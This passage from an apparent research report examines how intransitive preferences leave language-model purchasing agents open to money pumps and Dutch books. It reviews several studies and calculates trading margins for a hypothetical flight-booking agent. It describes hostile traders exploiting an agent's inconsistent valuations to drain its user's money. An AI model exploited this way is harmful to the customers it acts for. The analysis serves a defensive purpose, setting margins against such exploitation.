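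Both models had cycles, but GPT-4 consistently had far fewer. Incompetence at the game probably does not explain the cycles, since GPT-4 chose the better card in all 400 comparisons where one card was strictly better, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 389. Position bias may explain some of them, since the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted the answers separately.

When Lucassen and colleagues pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. This suggests a simple safeguard in which code looks for cycles in a model's recorded answers and asks the model to resolve them before it trades. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4's later choices were more consistent.

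*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) also found that inconsistency varied greatly between Llama models. It tested each model on five sets of gambles in six question formats, checking whether the model's choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and whether they fit a mixture of consistent rankings. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for 7 of the 11 violations and was the only model to fail both tests at once.

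Neither study measured how strong the cyclic preferences were. A cycle of choices shows that the smallest apparent gain in the loop is above zero, but a one-cent margin might be enough to stop the cycle. To set a margin, a developer needs either answers given in money, as in the study by Ford and colleagues, or token probabilities and a way to convert logits to dollars.

### Preferences that do not act as incentives

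A model's preferences can also be consistent in a questionnaire but have little effect on what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Their fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing.

They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. In each prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work was judged the best. If their preferences acted as incentives, the models should have written better when the promised outcome was one they ranked highly.

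The models' work was not noticeably better when they were promised a high-ranked outcome. Blind judges preferred that work 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant improvement. The judges could detect differences in effort, since they preferred work from prompts that stressed the importance of doing well 76.8% of the time. The promised outcome could also matter, since models wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful.

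The result is a reason not to set a trading margin from a separate survey of the model's preferences, though it concerns writing quality rather than trading, and a model might still swap towards outcomes it ranks highly even if they don't make it write better. A developer should measure the decisions the agent makes in its role, with the same instructions and the same kinds of offers. Trades should also be judged by their value to the user, who pays the fees, and a model can answer consistently and still be wrong about what the user wants.

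### Has anyone pumped a language-model agent?

We found no experiment that measured how much money a language-model agent would lose in cycles over a series of trades, or that varied its decision margin. The closest studies calculate what a trader could gain from a model's answers. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use a money pump to take wealth from the person a model acts for, but they tested choices between portfolios, not trades. Andrews cites a 2025 conference paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who observed that intransitive preferences leave models open to money pumps, but he reports no amounts.

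*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) comes closest to measuring a loss in money, although it studies probabilities instead of trades. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, it should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the share rises and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1.

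Andrews and Sarkar asked models for probabilities of events based on stock returns, and computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee from the answers. The incoherence was substantial, and it increased when the events had more logical connections. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold. A trader's wording might distort valuations of goods just as strongly.

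A direct test would be simple. Researchers could give an agent a starting holding and some money, have a program make it offers, and record its wealth under different margins. They could include honest offers to measure how much value the agent loses by using the margin. Until someone does this, any margin for a language-model agent rests on calculations from its answers to hypothetical questions.

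### A margin for a purchasing agent

Suppose a travel company uses GPT-5.5 to manage flight bookings that cost about $370 each. Other sellers offer to swap one booking for another, and the agent decides whether to accept. The customer wants to balance price and travel time, like one of the users Ford and colleagues described.

For that user, GPT-5.5's misfit on flights was $13. If noise explained all of it, s would be about $71 by the formula for the expected misfit. But fewer than one in 1,000 simulated datasets from a consistent model had a misfit as large, which suggests that s is below about $47 if the noise is roughly normal and the same for every query. We assume that s is $40, which leaves a typical persistent discrepancy of about $11.

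The margin has to cover the largest discrepancies as well as typical ones, because a trader can look for the largest. The data give some support for an allowance of $33, three times the typical discrepancy. In two of GPT-5.5's 18 flight comparisons, the two kinds of query disagreed by at least a quarter of the price. For a $370 flight, a quarter of the price is about $92 over a loop of three trades, or $31 per trade.

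To keep the risk of accepting at least one of 1,000 worthless offers to 1%, the agent also needs a margin of 4.3 standard deviations of the noise that remains after averaging. The next table shows the resulting margins and what they cost if the gains from good trades follow an exponential distribution with an average of $40 or $100 after the fee.

| Valuations per offer | Margin | Trades lost, $40 average | Value lost, $40 average | Trades lost, $100 average | Value lost, $100 average |
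|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $204 | 99% | 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 16 | $76 | 84% | 55% | 53% | 18% |
| 64 | $54 | 73% | 39% | 41% | 11% |

With a single valuation, the margin is more than half the price of a ticket, and the agent rarely trades. Averaging 16 valuations makes the margin usable if good trades are worth $100 on average, but not if they are worth $40. Increasing the number to 64 helps less, because the $33 allowance for discrepancies then makes up most of the margin.

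Avoiding every worthless trade is probably too strict a goal for this agent. The next table shows narrower margins, with 16 valuations per offer and an average gain of $40. The hostile trader offers worthless swaps that the agent overrates by the full $33, and charges the most profitable fee. The last column gives the number of hostile offers per 100 good ones above which the agent does better with the margin than without one.

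| Margin | Loss per hostile offer | Value of good trades lost | Hostile offers per 100 good ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $19.70 | 2% | – |
| $33 | $1.70 | 21% | 41 |
| $50 | $0.07 | 35% | 67 |
| $76 | less than $0.01 | 55% | 108 |

A $50 margin limits the loss over 1,000 hostile offers to about $70, and widening it to $76 saves almost nothing more. If hostile offers are rare, even $33 is too wide. The last column excludes honest offers that are bad for the customer, which a margin also blocks, so the true break-even points may be lower. But few traders will know exactly which swaps the agent overrates most, so the margin is less valuable than the table implies.

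The same approach fails for hotels. GPT-5.5's typical misfit there was about $106 on rooms that averaged $550, so a margin of three times the misfit would be nearly $320 before any allowance for noise. An agent with that margin would reject almost every realistic swap.

For both flights and hotels, the developer can avoid most of the problem by using only item queries and having code calculate every gain from stored averages of the answers. Discrepancies between item and offer-pair queries then no longer matter.

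The stored values may still be wrong. Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so their results don't show whether item queries or offer-pair queries come closer to what a customer would pay. When the two kinds of query rank the offers in opposite orders, as they did in up to one in eight comparisons, the agent could keep the current booking or ask the customer.
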